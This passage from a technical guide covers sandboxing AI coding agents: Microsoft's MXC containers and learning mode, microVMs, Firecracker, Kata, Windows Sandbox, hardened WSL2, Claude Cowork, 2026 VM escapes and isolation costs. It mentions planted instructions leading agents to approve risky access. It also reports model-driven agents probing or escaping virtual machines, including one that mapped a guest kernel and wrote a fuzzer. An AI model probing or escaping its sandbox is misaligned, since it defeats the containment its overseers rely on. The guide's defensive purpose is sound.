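On Linux, MXC used bubblewrap and made the entire disk readable before it applied the policy's own rules. The `invoices` policy would therefore hide the developer's SSH keys on Windows but leave them readable on Linux unless she added a rule to deny access, which MXC did enforce there. On macOS, MXC couldn't restrict connections by host name, so a policy with a list of permitted hosts still allowed connections to any host.

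The common format still saves harness developers from writing three separate sandboxes, but testing a policy on one system doesn't show that it works on the others.

### The session container

A process container shares the developer's desktop session and account. A session container runs the agent under a separate Windows account, in a separate session with its own desktop and clipboard. Microsoft recommends it for long jobs and for agents that operate other programs through their windows. In the preview, MXC set one up in these steps:

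1. MXC asks Windows to create a new account for the agent. Windows chooses the account's name.
2. MXC shares the folders in the policy with that account.
3. Windows starts the session, and MXC runs commands in it and passes their input and output to the harness.
4. When the work is finished, MXC stops the session and removes the account.

The harness can run many commands between the third and fourth steps, whereas the preview set up and removed the process container for every command. A session would be more convenient for an agent that needs to keep a test server running while it edits code.

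The new account can't normally read the developer's profile, her personal Windows settings or the secrets that Windows encrypts for her account. Unlike Codex's sandbox accounts, it gets no extra read permissions during setup, so her SSH keys stay private unless she shares the folder that holds them.

Sharing a folder gives the agent access to everything inside it, so a careless request to share `C:\Users` would expose every profile on the computer. The preview silently ignored requests to share whole drives and certain system folders, but its check compared only the text of the path, so it could miss another spelling of the same folder's path. According to a comment in the code, the check was an emergency measure and the proper fix belonged in Windows itself.

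Holmwood also couldn't determine what rights the new account had, because the Windows component that creates it was not yet public. If it is an ordinary standard account, it can still change folders that all users can write to, such as `C:\projects` with default permissions. The preview code that started a command in a session had options for input and output, the working folder, a time limit and environment variables, but none for network rules. Network access therefore needs a separate test in session containers, even if the same policy works in a process container.

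Microsoft had planned for the first release to support only sessions without user interaction. By October, Clubic was describing session containers as having their own graphical environment, in which agents can use applications. The `invoices` tests don't need a desktop, so a process container is enough.

### Writing a policy with learning mode

The hardest part of using AppContainer is finding out what a program needs. The release offers three modes for this:

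| Mode | A forbidden operation | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | MXC blocks it | None |
| Learning | MXC blocks it | A JSON report lists the attempt |
| Permissive | MXC lets it through, unless some other Windows protection stops it | A JSON report lists the attempt |

According to Clubic, the reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

Suppose the developer starts with a policy that covers only her project and the scratch folder, and runs the tests in learning mode. Python fails to start, and the report lists Python's installation folder, which is in her user profile. She adds that folder as read-only. On the second run, `pytest` can't write its cache at the top of the project. Turning off the cache is better than making the whole project writable. The third report might show that a test tried to contact a currency-exchange website. She could replace the website's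 response with fixed data in the test and keep network access blocked.

She has to judge each entry because the report lists what the code tried to do, but not whether it should be allowed. If the SSH folder appears in the report, the right response is to leave it blocked and find out which command tried to access it. A harness that automatically added every refused path to the policy would allow access to the paths an attacker wants as well as those Python needs. The agent shouldn't approve additions either, since a planted instruction could cause it to approve a path the attacker wants.

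Learning mode usually takes several rounds because a program often stops at the first missing file. Permissive mode can collect the whole list in one run, but it lets the forbidden operations happen. It is suitable only for code the developer would be willing to run without a sandbox, not for a package she has just downloaded. CodeReport Global gives a similar warning about `wxc-exec --audit`, a diagnostic option in MXC's command-line program. Microsoft says this option disables the sandbox's security.

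### What is stable, and how far to trust it

The October release includes four types of container:

| Type | Status | Microsoft's main use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Process container | Generally available on Windows 11, macOS and Linux | Quick commands and AI-generated code in the user's own environment |
| Session container | Generally available on Windows 11 | Long jobs and desktop automation |
| WSL container | Part of the release on Windows 11 | Linux tools and development environments |
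| MicroVM | Experimental | Sensitive data and untrusted code from outside |

IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* lists the minimum Windows builds from Microsoft's documentation. Process containers need at least build 26100.9278 on version 24H2 and 26200.9278 on 25H2. Session containers need at least 26100.9550 on 24H2 and 26200.9550 on 25H2. On 26H2, both need at least 26300.9550. Running `winver` shows the installed build.

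Some of the controls for companies are not yet available. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft plans to let administrators manage process containers "soon" through Intune, its service for managing company computers. Microsoft also has not finished the identity controls that would separate an agent's activity from an employee's, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026).

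The preview's documentation said that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently," which covered every type, including the virtual machines. Microsoft promised to fix the overly permissive policies before a wider release, and its October announcement says that MXC enforces the declared limits at run time. This claim is stronger than the preview's, but it isn't a promise that hostile code can't escape. CodeReport Global, which worked from Microsoft's release pages, cites no such promise for any of the four types and warns readers not to treat general availability as a security certification.

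Microsoft has for years fixed escapes from ordinary AppContainers as security flaws, which is some reassurance about process containers, but those fixes don't help if a policy grants too much access. The safety of session containers depends largely on the rights of the new account. Microsoft suggests microVMs for untrusted outside code, but they are the one type it still calls experimental. A cautious user would therefore treat process and session containers as good protection against mistakes and ordinary planted instructions, and use something else for code that may attack Windows itself.

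Only the MXC types that start a virtual machine use a hypervisor for isolation. The default process container relies on the host's Windows kernel. SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* describes MXC as a "hypervisor-backed isolation layer", and someone who believed this might run a hostile program in a process container and expect a virtual machine to contain it.

### Which agents use MXC

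MXC sandboxes only the commands that an application runs through it, so installing a suitable version of Windows doesn't by itself sandbox every agent.

At the October release, Microsoft listed support in these products:

- OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, both coding agents
- OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent
- Replit, a service for building software with AI
- LM Studio, which runs language models on the user's own computer
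- Unsloth AI, which makes tools for training and running models
- OpenShell, Nvidia's software for confining autonomous agents, which adds its own controls on network access and credentials

Tools that support the sandbox don't always turn it on by default. In the GitHub Copilot app, the user has to enable "Sandbox new sessions" for each project, and the command-line version has a `/sandbox` command. Codex also didn't prefer MXC by default when OpenAI added support for it.

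Microsoft listed Claude Code among the products that would add MXC support later, along with the agent Manus, the AI search service Perplexity and the app launcher Raycast. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Code's own sandbox ran on macOS, Linux and WSL2 but not directly on Windows. Until Anthropic announces MXC support, a Windows user should run Claude Code inside WSL2, with `failIfUnavailable` turned on in case the sandbox can't start.

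## Virtual machines, WSL and Windows Sandbox

A virtual machine runs the agent's commands on a separate kernel, called the guest kernel. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of only the virtual machine and must still escape it to reach the host. How much this protects the developer depends on what the host shares with the guest. WSL2, the Linux virtual machine that many Windows users already have, can access nearly all of the user's Windows files by default.

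### What a separate kernel changes

When `pytest` opens a file in a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles the system call. The processor runs the guest's instructions directly, in a special mode, and translates the guest's memory addresses so that they lead only to memory the host has set aside for it. The host gets involved mainly when the guest needs a device. Reading from the disk, for example, goes roughly like this:

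1. The guest kernel writes a request for some disk blocks into memory that it shares with the host, then notifies the virtual disk.
2. The processor leaves guest mode. The hypervisor (KVM on Linux) passes the notification to an ordinary program on the host that imitates the disk.
3. That program checks the request and reads the data, usually from one large file that holds the guest's whole disk.
4. It copies the data into the guest's memory, and the guest carries on.

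A program that used Copy Fail inside such a guest could become root there. To reach the host, it would then need another flaw in the hypervisor, an emulated device or other host code that handles the guest's data.

Companies that run strangers' programs rely on this difference. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does not use containers to separate its customers, according to its bulletin on flaws in runC, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025). Microsoft likewise regards a Windows container with its own virtual machine as a robust security boundary, and one that shares the host's kernel as unsuitable for hostile code.

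### What the guest can still reach

The hypervisor is much smaller than a whole kernel, but a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the entire host. Optional features make the hypervisor larger. Nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines, is one that few agents need.

Each virtual device is a program, or part of one, that has to interpret whatever the guest sends it. Disks and serial ports need fairly little code, while graphics cards and USB controllers need a lot. A guest that only runs tests can do without most virtual devices.

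Shared folders let a guest pass data to the host without exploiting a flaw. For example, a Git hook that the guest writes to a writable `invoices` folder runs on the host when someone there runs the Git command that triggers it.

The guest's network traffic also passes through the host. The guest can't make system calls to the host's kernel, but that kernel still has to process packets that may come from hostile code. The packets may also reach a database on the host or a printer on the local network. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that runs customers' code in virtual machines, warns that agents don't need to escape the virtual machine if they can find one network path that nobody considered.

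### Firecracker

Firecracker is an open-source program from AWS that starts microVMs. It uses KVM for the processor and memory, and imitates only a handful of devices itself, chiefly disks, a network card, a serial port and a socket for talking to the host. This configuration would run the `invoices` tests:

```json
{
  "boot-source": {
    "kernel_image_path": "vmlinux",
    "boot_args": "console=ttyS0 reboot=k panic=1"
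  },
  "drives": [
    { "drive_id": "system", "path_on_host": "python.ext4",
      "is_root_device": true, "is_read_only": true },
    { "drive_id": "work", "path_on_host": "invoices.ext4",
      "is_root_device": false, "is_read_only": false }
  ],
  "machine-config": { "vcpu_count": 2, "mem_size_mib": 4096 }
}
```

`vmlinux` is the guest kernel. The developer has to build `python.ext4`, a disk image with Python, the packages and a startup script that runs `pytest` and then shuts the machine down. The configuration lists no network card, so the guest has no network access.

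The project is on a second disk image because Firecracker gives guests disks rather than shared folders. The harness copies the project onto the image before the run and copies the results back afterwards. Copying is awkward for someone who edits code all day, but it lets the harness leave out `.env` and `.git`, and it keeps the guest's changes out of the real project until the harness copies them back.

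Firecracker itself is an ordinary process on the host, and it reads requests that hostile code may have written. An attacker who takes it over gets all its rights, so it should run in a sandbox too. AWS supplies a program for this called the jailer, which AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls a second line of defence. The jailer runs Firecracker under an account with few rights, limits its file access to a small folder of its own, and puts it in separate namespaces. A seccomp filter also limits its system calls. If a developer starts Firecracker directly as root, only the seccomp filter applies.

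Two flaws from 2026 show why both layers need updates. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described an error in the code that connects virtual devices. The error might let someone with root rights in the guest crash Firecracker or run code on the host. The January bulletin described how a symbolic link could make the jailer overwrite files on the host. AWS releases the jailer with each version of Firecracker, so it is easy to update them together.

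Vercel's sandbox combines these parts on physical servers rented from Amazon. Each customer's code runs in a Linux container inside its own microVM. Vercel treats the container as a convenience for developers and assumes that hostile code already has root access in it and full control of the guest kernel. The firewall runs on the host, where code in the guest can't change it. It checks outgoing connections and DNS lookups against the customer's rules, and can add credentials to approved requests so that the credentials never enter the guest.

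### Kata Containers

Kata Containers runs ordinary container images in small virtual machines, so teams don't have to build disk images by hand. When Kubernetes creates a pod, Kata starts a virtual machine, and a helper program inside it creates the containers. Kata can use several programs to imitate the hardware, including Firecracker and QEMU, which is older and much larger than Firecracker and supports far more devices.

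To switch the Agent Sandbox example from gVisor to Kata, the developer would only need to change `runtimeClassName` from `gvisor` to the name her cluster's administrator gave Kata. Programs then run on a real Linux kernel, so they shouldn't run into the gaps in gVisor's imitation of Linux. But Kata needs hardware virtualisation, so on most rented cloud servers it depends on nested virtualisation, as gVisor's KVM platform does.

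When Kata uses QEMU as its virtual machine monitor, it can share folders between host and guest. This is convenient, but it adds another service on the host that hostile code can attack. Firecracker doesn't support shared folders, so Kata has to use virtual disks with it instead.

### The choices on Windows

Several Windows features use Hyper-V, Windows' own hypervisor. They differ more in what they share with the host than in how they separate the kernels.

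| Feature | Windows edition | How it shares files | What persists | Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Sandbox | Pro, Enterprise or Education | Folders named in a configuration file | Only changes to writable shared folders | Yes |
| Windows container, process isolation | Windows Server; Pro and Enterprise for development and testing | Folders mapped when the container starts | The container's own files until someone deletes it | Yes, without a desktop |
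| Windows container, Hyper-V isolation | Windows Server, Pro or Enterprise | Folders mapped when the container starts | The container's own files until someone deletes it | Yes, without a desktop |
| WSL2 | Any desktop edition, including Home | All the host's fixed drives by default | The whole Linux system | Not in the guest, but by default the guest can start them on the host |
| WSL containers | Windows 11 | Folders the user mounts | The container's own files until someone deletes it | No |

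Only containers with process isolation share the host's kernel. MXC can start some of the others for a harness, but the differences in the table still apply.

### Windows Sandbox

Windows Sandbox opens a fresh copy of Windows in a window and deletes that copy when the user closes it. It uses most of the host's system files, so the user doesn't have to download an image. By default it has a network connection and shares the clipboard with the host, though an agent's tests don't need either.

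The file below, saved as `invoices.wsb`, runs the tests when the developer opens it. It needs a spare copy of Python in `C:\Users\dev\sandbox-python`, with `pytest` and `tabulate` installed.

```xml
<Configuration>
  <Networking>Disable</Networking>
  <ClipboardRedirection>Disable</ClipboardRedirection>
  <VGpu>Disable</VGpu>
  <AudioInput>Disable</AudioInput>
  <ProtectedClient>Enable</ProtectedClient>
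  <MemoryInMB>4096</MemoryInMB>
  <MappedFolders>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\Users\dev\work\invoices</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\invoices</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>true</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\Users\dev\sandbox-python</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\python</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>true</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
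    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\Users\dev\scratch\results</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\results</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>false</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
  </MappedFolders>
  <LogonCommand>
    <Command>cmd.exe /c "C:\python\python.exe -m pytest -p no:cacheprovider C:\invoices\tests > C:\results\tests.txt 2>&amp;1"</Command>
  </LogonCommand>
</Configuration>
```

The whole project is read-only in the guest. The agent edits it on the host with the harness's file tools, and the guest only runs the edited code and writes a report to the `results` folder. The developer should move `.env` out of the project first, because the guest could read it. She has to close the window herself if a test never ends.

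`ProtectedClient` puts the host program that displays the guest's window into an AppContainer, for the same reason Firecracker has a jailer. Code in the guest may run as administrator there, which matters less than usual because Windows deletes the guest afterwards.

Windows Sandbox works well for trying an unfamiliar installer or running a test suite once, but it is poorly suited to an agent that works for days, because the agent would have to reinstall its tools in each new session.

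### Windows containers

A Windows container, like a Linux one, starts from an image, so the tools are ready at every launch. Microsoft's *Isolation Modes* explains that the same image can run with process isolation, where the container shares the host's kernel, or with Hyper-V isolation, where each container runs in a small virtual machine.

Microsoft illustrates the difference between process isolation and Hyper-V isolation by running `ping` in a container and then looking for it on the host. Under process isolation, `ping` appears among the host's processes, with the same process number as in the container. Under Hyper-V isolation, `ping` does not appear on the host, but `vmwp`, the process that runs the virtual machine, does.

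By default, Docker uses Hyper-V isolation on Windows Pro and Enterprise but process isolation on Windows Server. A script that a developer tested safely on a laptop may therefore share the host's kernel when it runs on a server. Adding `--isolation=hyperv` to the command selects Hyper-V isolation on both.

Microsoft treats an escape from a Hyper-V container as a security flaw, but treats an escape from a process-isolated container as one only if the code had no administrator rights inside the container. Microsoft recommends running programs as `ContainerUser`, the less powerful of the two built-in accounts, which is sensible in either isolation mode.

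Users can weaken the isolation in both modes by sharing folders, network ports or named pipes (channels that Windows programs use to communicate with each other). Docker on Windows receives instructions through a named pipe, and sharing that pipe is as dangerous as mounting the Docker socket on Linux.

### WSL2: closing the way back to Windows

WSL2 runs a real Linux kernel in a Hyper-V virtual machine, but Microsoft designed it to make Linux and Windows work together, and two of its defaults undo most of the isolation. WSL2 mounts the Windows drives as folders in Linux, so Linux code can read the developer's SSH keys at `/mnt/c/Users/dev/.ssh`. A Linux command can also start a Windows program, which then runs outside the virtual machine with the developer's rights.

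An agent in an unmodified WSL2 system can therefore do nearly everything it could do directly on Windows. A sandbox inside WSL2 blocks only some of this access. For example, Claude Code's sandbox still lets commands read the Windows drives by default.

To turn this access off, the developer can create a separate Linux installation for the agent from PowerShell:

```powershell
wsl --install Ubuntu --name invoices-agent
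```

Inside it, she creates an ordinary account with `sudo useradd -m -s /bin/bash coder` and puts these lines in `/etc/wsl.conf`:

```ini
[automount]
enabled = false
mountFsTab = false

[interop]
enabled = false
appendWindowsPath = false

[user]
default = coder
```

`automount` controls whether the Windows drives are mounted automatically, and `interop` controls whether Linux can start Windows programs. The settings take effect after she runs `wsl --terminate invoices-agent` in PowerShell and starts the installation again. `/mnt/c` should then be empty or missing.

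The new account, `coder`, can't use `sudo`. The account that Ubuntu creates during installation can, and anyone with root access could mount the drives again or edit the file. When the developer needs to install something, she can log in as root from Windows with `wsl -d invoices-agent -u root`.

Git can no longer fetch a login stored in Windows, `code .` doesn't open VS Code, and a tool that needs a browser login has to print the address instead of opening it. The project also has to be inside the Linux installation. Windows programs can still open it there through `\\wsl.localhost\invoices-agent`, so a planted hook or settings file is dangerous again as soon as she uses Windows tools on the folder.

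Two weaknesses remain. All of a user's WSL2 installations run in the same virtual machine with the same kernel, so code that gains root through a Linux flaw might reach Windows or another installation. These settings also don't restrict internet access. To restrict it, she can use the bubblewrap sandbox in Codex or Claude Code inside the new installation, with Claude Code's optional filter for Unix sockets turned on. Together, the settings and the sandbox protect `invoices` well.

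### WSL containers

The WSL container feature runs Linux containers on Windows without third-party software such as Docker. Microsoft introduced it in June (*WSL container is now available for public preview*, 2026), and Mynavi News reports that it became generally available on 29 September. Its command, `wslc`, has options similar to Docker's. Windows programs can also start containers directly, and Microsoft mentions limiting a Linux process's access to the host as one reason to do so.

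This is a better starting point for an agent than ordinary WSL2, because a container normally gets only the folders its user chooses, while WSL2 is a whole Linux system designed to share with Windows. The developer could try the Docker script for `invoices` with `wslc`. She should first check that `wslc` supports each hardening option, then look from inside the container for Windows drives and anything else she did not mean to share.

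The June preview sent the containers' network traffic through Windows by default, using a relay that Microsoft then called experimental. The relay was meant for compatibility with company networks, but it also lets Windows' own network policies apply to the traffic. It doesn't restrict containers to a list of allowed sites, so an agent that downloads packages still needs an egress proxy.

WSL containers give companies more control than most local sandboxes do. Administrators can forbid the containers or restrict where their images come from. Microsoft's security software, Defender for Endpoint, can report on processes, files and network activity inside them.

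### Claude Cowork

Anthropic built Cowork for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. It therefore wanted a boundary that works without approval prompts, and chose a virtual machine on the user's own computer. On macOS, Cowork uses Apple's virtualisation framework. On Windows, it uses the Host Compute Service, which also manages Hyper-V containers. The guest runs Linux in both cases.

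The guest can access only the host files in the workspace that the user selected and in a `.claude` folder. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option suits files that an agent should sort but never delete, such as contracts or photographs. These files still need a backup, because the agent could still overwrite their contents. Company administrators can limit which folders employees may mount.

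The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the encrypted store for passwords, and the guest gets only its restricted session token. Keeping credentials outside the guest moves some of the risk to the program that uses them for the guest. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw of this kind in Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in microVMs while a proxy on the host adds the credentials. A change to a third-party add-on could make the proxy send a key to a destination the user had not approved, without anything escaping from the virtual machine. Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November in version 0.55.0.

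Anthropic has moved the loop that calls the model from the guest to the host, so that users still have an agent if the guest fails to start. It has also moved local MCP servers to the host. Inside the guest, they were hard to audit and broke when Anthropic updated the virtual machine, and some needed a database or another program on the host.

 

Both changes made Cowork more reliable, but local MCP servers run on the host as ordinary software with the user's rights, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they do. A user or an administrator has to decide which ones to trust.

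Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would keep working if code in the guest became root. The other four depend on the guest. The proxy that Anthropic added after the upload attack also runs inside the guest, so code with root there might be able to interfere with it. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, so it doesn't have this weakness.

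The isolation caused a problem that Anthropic had not foreseen. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. The software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running, but not what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that requires live monitoring may prefer WSL containers, even if they are otherwise less convenient.

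### After the breaches of 2026

Researchers broke out of virtual machines several times in 2026. In the most prominent case, during Vercel's sandbox challenge, a researcher used a flaw in the host kernel's network code to gain control of the host. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* at first attributed that flaw to KVM, and reported no confirmed attacks.

Patching the host is most urgent, because no change inside a guest can fix a flaw of this kind. AWS said in a bulletin on 15 October, quoted by iTnews, that EC2, Lambda and Fargate customers needed to do nothing. People who run their own KVM hosts had to install a new kernel and restart. AlmaLinux offered test versions of its fix on 16 October (*PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)*, 2026), while SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing theirs at the end of the month.

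A guest with few devices gives an attacker less to work with while the host waits for a patch. The attack on Vercel's challenge required the guest to send network packets, so the Firecracker configuration for `invoices`, which has no network card, would have given it no way in. Nested virtualisation is another feature to remove. For a KVM flaw on AMD processors in November, Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* advised users to turn it off until a fix was available. On an AMD host, this command does so after a restart:

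```bash
echo "options kvm_amd nested=0" | sudo tee /etc/modprobe.d/kvm-nested.conf
```

The program that runs the virtual machine also needs to be confined. The researcher's published demonstration ran Firecracker as root without the jailer, a setup AWS does not intend for production. The jailer would have limited what an attacker could do after taking over Firecracker, but it can't fix a flaw in the host kernel.

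Models with strong hacking ability call for more caution. The researcher's team used an OpenAI model for most of the reasoning and spent less than $700 on it. Vercel's technology chief ran a model without safeguards in the company's sandbox. It didn't escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a fuzzer to look for flaws. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) concludes that traditional virtual machines are inadequate for such agents.

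Anyone who tests a model's hacking skills, or runs one with its safeguards removed, should therefore use a separate physical computer with no credentials and no other work on it. A different device should control the computer's network connection, because a model that took over the computer could also change its firewall. For an ordinary coding agent working on `invoices`, a virtual machine on an up-to-date laptop is ample.

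## What isolation costs in time, memory and lost convenience

A sandbox takes time to start and may then slow down system calls and file operations. It also holds memory, even while the agent waits for the model. Some work fails inside a sandbox or needs a person to fix the problem. Benchmarks mostly cover startup times, which are easy to measure, but the failures probably matter more to a developer running one agent on one laptop.

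### Starting a sandbox

Published starting times differ partly because testers stop timing at different points. Blaxel's *Sandbox performance optimization*, a guide from a company that sells sandboxes, gives 125 milliseconds (ms) as the Firecracker project's own target for starting a microVM. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts E2B, a hosted service that uses Firecracker, at under 200 ms. But when The Code, a newsletter for programmers, tried E2B in August 2026, starting a sandbox took 610 ms. According to the newsletter, advertised times often end when a stripped-down kernel is idle, before the sandbox has prepared its files, network connection and Python. This explanation is plausible, though the newsletter gives little detail about its method.

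Downloading an image takes far longer than starting it. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Readie* that a container whose image was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking the layer with three large Python libraries took 15 of those seconds. A developer who builds her image beforehand, as for `invoices`, avoids this delay.

Python then has to load the libraries. Importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds from source code, and 1.0 to 2.8 seconds from bytecode, the compiled form that Python runs. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox with the library already in memory, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A sandbox that discards its files also discards any bytecode Python saved there, so packages should be compiled when the image is built, as `pip` normally does.

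In November 2026, gVisor's developers reported restoring a 2 GiB sandbox from a snapshot on a slow disk in 0.94 seconds, down from 5.1. The formula that Sivaraman and colleagues fitted to their measurements gives 6.7 seconds for the same size. They may have used an older version of gVisor, in which case their figures overstate current restore times.

| Sandbox | What the time covers | Time | Hardware and version |
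|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Starting a trivial command | about 1 ms | Six-core AMD workstation, 8 GB of memory |
| Sandlock | Starting a trivial command | about 6 ms | The same workstation |
| Container, image not on the machine | Download, start and three imports | 17.4 s | 1 Gbit/s connection |
| gVisor, in Sivaraman and colleagues | Restoring a snapshot | 0.32 s, plus 3.1 ms per MB | Two 48-core AMD EPYC 7552 processors, 1 TB of memory; gVisor version not stated |
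| gVisor, November 2026 | Restoring 2 GiB | 0.94 s from a slow disk, 0.07 s if the host still has the files in memory | gVisor developers' own test |
| Firecracker | Design target | 125 ms | None stated |
| E2B (hosted Firecracker) | Starting a sandbox | 610 ms | 2 virtual processors, 1 GB of memory, August 2026 |

Some containers start slowly even when their image is already on the machine. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 144 programming tasks with Claude Code in Podman containers, using images that averaged 3.5 GB, on a 24-core Intel Core Ultra 9 285K with 128 GB of memory. Starting the container and the agent took more than a minute, or 31 to 48% of each task's total time. Most of the delay came from Podman changing the ownership of every file in the image to match its user namespace. Anyone who runs large images without root rights may see the same delay and mistake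 it for a slow agent.

### Why calculations barely slow down and installations do

gVisor delays system calls but not calculations, so the slowdown depends on how many calls a program makes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted these calls on a rented server with Linux 6.8. In an ordinary container, one run of `echo`, which prints a line of text, made about 600 calls. Importing pandas and NumPy made about 9,100, largely because Python has to find, open and read so many files.

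Suppose gVisor adds 10 microseconds to each call. The import then takes 0.09 seconds longer, which is too little to notice. Installing a JavaScript project with 50,000 small files, at an assumed ten calls per file, takes 5 seconds longer. A test that calculates for ten seconds and makes few calls takes hardly any longer.

gVisor's developers chose their benchmarks to cover this range. Video encoding makes few system calls. Training a model on the processor makes somewhat more, since it has to read its data. Compiling a large C++ library makes a great many, and so does Redis, which does little except receive and answer small requests. Most of a coding agent's work is nearer the compiler's end of the range, because it searches repositories, installs packages and starts test runners.

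Maiti estimates that gVisor also adds 2 to 5 ms to each new TCP connection, but doesn't explain how he measured this. Model replies took 500 to 3,000 ms in the same deployment, so an error in the estimate would make little difference.

Under Firecracker, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted only about 160 host calls per run, whether they ran `echo` or the import. They warn against comparing totals between types of sandbox, because the totals exclude the guest kernel's work. Virtual machines also lose time in other ways. *BunshinRL* (2026) points out that the host schedules the virtual processors and the guest then schedules its processes on those, so every process waits in two queues. A busy guest also can't use the host's idle processors.

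Other sandboxes on a shared server can also slow a program down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a test in which one program allocated memory for 80 minutes while up to seven others did the same. The program slowed down as more of the others started, whether it ran directly on the host, in an ordinary container or under gVisor. Under Firecracker it kept its speed, because the microVM had already obtained its memory from the host. gVisor was slower than an ordinary container from the start because it keeps two sets of memory mappings.

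### Older measurements of gVisor

Academic comparisons of gVisor and Firecracker from 2019 and 2020 are out of date because gVisor has since changed how it handles system calls and files. gVisor's own *Performance Guide* is also out of date, since most of its figures were measured using ptrace, the platform that Systrap replaced.

Systrap reduces its overhead as it runs. On ordinary PC processors, after gVisor catches a system call, it can replace the instruction that made the call with a jump to its own code. When the program reaches that point again, the call needs neither the filter nor the signal.

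Ranjan (2023) explains in *Rootfs Overlay* that gVisor now keeps a container's changes to its own file system inside the sandbox, instead of passing each one to the host. With this change, a stress test that creates and modifies huge numbers of files took 3.2 seconds instead of 263. Ranjan cautions against expecting such a large gain in real programs. In a more realistic test, compiling a C++ library, the change halved gVisor's overhead.

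The overlay doesn't cover folders mounted from the host, such as the `invoices` workspace. gVisor introduced directfs for those folders. Ranjan (2023) reports in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* that looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast and that a set of real workloads took 12% less time. A developer who finds gVisor slow can therefore gain some speed by moving package caches and build output from the mounted workspace into the container's own files, which the overlay does cover.

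The remaining overhead depends on the job. At Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, 70% of applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%, according to gVisor (2021). Those applications were long-running and Ant had tuned gVisor for them, so an agent's short commands will probably have higher overhead.

New measurements can also be wrong. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) measured gVisor reading and writing a file five to six times faster than an ordinary container. A gVisor developer replied that something must be wrong with the test. The developer working on `invoices` would learn more from timing her own test suite with and without the sandbox.

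### Files shared between Windows and Linux

Under WSL2, a Linux program can work on a project in `/mnt/c`, but the files are on the Windows drive, so each request to open a file or look up its details has to leave the virtual machine and come back. Copying one large file this way is tolerable, but running `git status` or installing JavaScript packages involves thousands of small requests and can take many times longer than on WSL2's own disk. Windows programs that open Linux files through `\\wsl.localhost` have the same problem, because their requests have to go into the virtual machine and back.

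Microsoft advises keeping a project in the file system of the operating system that runs its tools. For an agent in WSL2, that means the Linux file system, which also suits the locked-down WSL2 installation, where the Windows drives are missing. To check whether the speed difference matters for a project, a developer can copy it to both file systems and run `time git status` in each.

### Memory

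The agent and its tools usually need more memory than the sandbox does. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Code used about 185 MB. Test runs and package installations typically raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. gVisor adds a small amount per sandbox, which is mostly fixed but grows with the number of open files and connections.

These short peaks make it hard to choose a memory limit. One medical-imaging project averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, so it would barely have fitted within the 4 GB limit for `invoices`. If the whole agent runs in the container, exceeding the limit may kill the agent along with the test and lose the conversation so far, whereas only the command fails if the harness runs outside.

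MicroVMs use more memory than containers because each guest kernel keeps its own copy of various records and tends not to release unused memory while it has plenty. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes machines at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that each ran at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The workloads differed, so microVMs don't necessarily need four times as much memory, but the gap is large. In a more direct comparison on a set of web tasks, peak memory use was 43% lower for BunshinRL, which copies running containers, than for a system based on microVMs.

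Much of this memory is idle while agents wait for the model. *TenonAgent* (2026) ran agents in Firecracker on hosts with 8, 12 and 16 GB of memory, much like ordinary laptops. Without its scheme for reclaiming memory from waiting microVMs, only 20 to 70% of attempts succeeded, and many failed because memory ran out. A 16 GB laptop can easily run one microVM, but it may run out of memory with several agents at once.

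### Failures that only look like the sandbox's fault

*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that after Tencent's fixes, 86.9% of the company's test cases passed under gVisor, compared with 86.8% in ordinary containers.

About 13% of the cases also failed in ordinary containers. Someone who had run them only under gVisor could have blamed it for those failures. One Android project failed frequently under gVisor, apparently because two parts of its build tried to write and delete the same folder at once. It also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls only made the collision more likely, and running the two build steps separately fixed the failures.

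An incompatibility can also hurt performance. A small error in gVisor's version of one system call made `tmux`, a program that manages terminal sessions, use 97% of a processor core while idle, compared with almost none in an ordinary container.

Tan and colleagues also warn that the number of processors a Python program detects may differ from the number the sandbox lets it use. A test runner that starts one worker per processor could then start sixteen workers in a sandbox limited to two processors. For `invoices`, the developer should set the number of workers herself.

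### A session of 400 commands

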